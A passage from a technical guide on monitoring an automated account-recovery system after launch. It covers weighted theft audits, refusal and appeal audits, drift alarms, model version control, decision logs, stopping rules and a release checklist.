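After launch, the service mostly learns about mistakes from the people affected. But the owner of a dormant account may never notice a theft, and an owner who is locked out may leave without reporting it. In both cases, the mistake is missing from the records.

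Random audits of granted requests can find unreported thefts. To find more with the same effort, a service can audit doubtful grants more often, but it must then correct for this. Suppose it makes 110,000 automatic grants a month, 10,000 of them close to the threshold. It audits 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the other 100,000, and finds six thefts in the first group and one in the second:

(6 × 10) + (1 × 50) = 110 thefts, or 0.1% of grants

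Dividing seven thefts by 3,000 audits would have given 0.23%. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because nearly half of it comes from one case.

Refusals need their own audits. The service can send a random sample of them to a reviewer, who asks each owner whether the request was genuine. The answers also provide training data for the next version of the model.

The latest version of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* adds recommended measures for continuously evaluating identity systems. It lists confirmed, suspected and reported fraud separately, along with failed attempts, abandoned attempts and requests for redress. Counting abandoned attempts is useful because it includes people who gave up without failing a step. Another measure, a failure rate adjusted for suspected fraud, can look better than it should when the system wrongly suspects more legitimate users, because the adjustment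 can remove them from the count.

Appeals show which rules cause mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are. Suppose the service refuses 1,000 requests, 100 people appeal and 40 of them win. At least 4% of the refusals were wrong, and the true share could be much higher if many wrongly refused owners never appealed. Reporting 40% would be a mistake, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Appeals might fall because decisions have improved or because the appeal link has become harder to find, so the service should also count how many people open the appeal page.

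### Drift and what to do about an alarm

Drift can start with users, attackers or the system's own inputs. For example, customers may buy a new phone model, thieves may find a new source of home internet connections, or a vendor may change how it reports locations. Some changes show up within hours in failed lookups, scores or the escalation rate, but a rise in thefts may take weeks to appear. The service therefore needs alarms on both the early signals and the thefts.

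An alarm needs a limit that reflects ordinary variation. If the service normally escalates 1,000 of its 5,000 daily requests, chance alone will usually move that number by about 30 in either direction. Weekends and holidays will move it more, so engineers should set the limit from past days. They should also keep the number of alarms down, because twenty measures that each give a false alarm on 1% of days will together produce about one false alarm every five days. Some events should raise an alarm the first time they happen, such as a reset link sent to an address not on file.

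Monitoring practice is still immature. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues at NIST reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found that trusted standards are lacking, drift is hard to detect, and there is no agreement on how often to check a system. One participant said it was unclear what anyone planned to do when monitoring found an anomaly. Each alarm should therefore have a named person responsible for it and a planned response, such as raising a threshold or pausing one type of request.

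### Model updates and logs

A new model can change how often the system escalates, so a service that buys a model from a vendor should lock the version where it can and keep the previous one available.

Chatrath and colleagues match the amount of retesting to what has changed. If only the target, review cost or assumed reviewer success changes, the organisation can recalculate from saved results. If the definition of success changes, it can rescore those results, provided the records contain everything needed to apply the new definition. A significant change to the model, tools or customers requires new runs. The held-out cases also become less useful over time, because each time engineers see the results and adjust the system, it becomes better suited to those cases. The service should therefore keep adding recent cases.

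Reviewers need up-to-date accuracy figures too. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs when told that the error rate was 3%, and in none when told the true rate.

Engineers can reconstruct a decision only if the service records it as it happens. The log should contain the request, the value or failure of every lookup, the risk score, the probability, the thresholds, the results of the fixed checks, and the versions of the model and code. For an escalated case, it should also contain what the reviewer saw and did. Engineers can test the log by trying to reproduce randomly chosen old decisions. The service should limit who can read these records and delete them on a schedule, as it should with a login history.

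### Switching automation off

The service should decide before launch what would make it stop, because after launch people will have reasons to wait for more evidence. If a fixed check fails, the service should stop the affected action immediately. The rule for audit results needs to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is one theft per 1,000 grants. If the true rate is at that limit, 3,000 random audits in a month would find three thefts on average. They would find eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable stopping point. If they find one to seven, the service can investigate each theft and put off any expansion. Faster alarms matter because this rule is slow: if the theft rate rose to 0.3%, the rule would stop the system in the first month only about two times in three.

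Switching off automation also requires another way to handle requests. A team that normally reviews 1,000 requests a day can't handle 5,000. The service could instead ask everyone for stronger proof, add a waiting period, or stop automation only for the affected action or score range. It must also cancel links and changes that have not yet taken effect, since stopping new decisions doesn't affect earlier ones.

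### An acceptance checklist

The figures below suit the service with 5,000 reset requests a day, if it wants 95% reliability overall and accepts at most one theft per 1,000 automatic grants. Other services should set their own figures based on how much harm their mistakes do. Together, the first two tests give a lower limit of about 95.2% for overall reliability (0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.866).

| Stage | Test | Requirement |
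|---|---|---|
| Before release | Frozen policy on 2,000 held-out requests | Decides 1,600 alone, with at most 32 errors |
| Before release | Reviewers on 300 escalated requests | At least 270 right |
| Before release | Scripted attacks on every fixed check | None succeeds by any route |
| Before release | 200 staged thefts that copy the owner's device and location | At most 10 succeed |
| Before release | Silent run | 28 days; no thefts in 3,000 random audits of requests the system would have granted |
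| Release | 5%, 25%, then 100% of accounts | At least 14 days at each of the first two stages, with no reason to stop |
| Every month | Random audits of 3,000 grants and 300 refusals | No thefts; investigate one to seven and delay expansion |
| Every month | Reconstruct 20 random decisions from the logs | All 20 give the original result |
| After a significant change to the model, tools or customers | Repeat the tests required before release | Same requirements, on new cases |
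| Every three months | Practise switching automation off | Complete within 10 minutes |
| At any time | Stop automatic grants | One reset link to an address not on file, eight thefts in a month's audits, or 10% of device lookups failing for 10 minutes |
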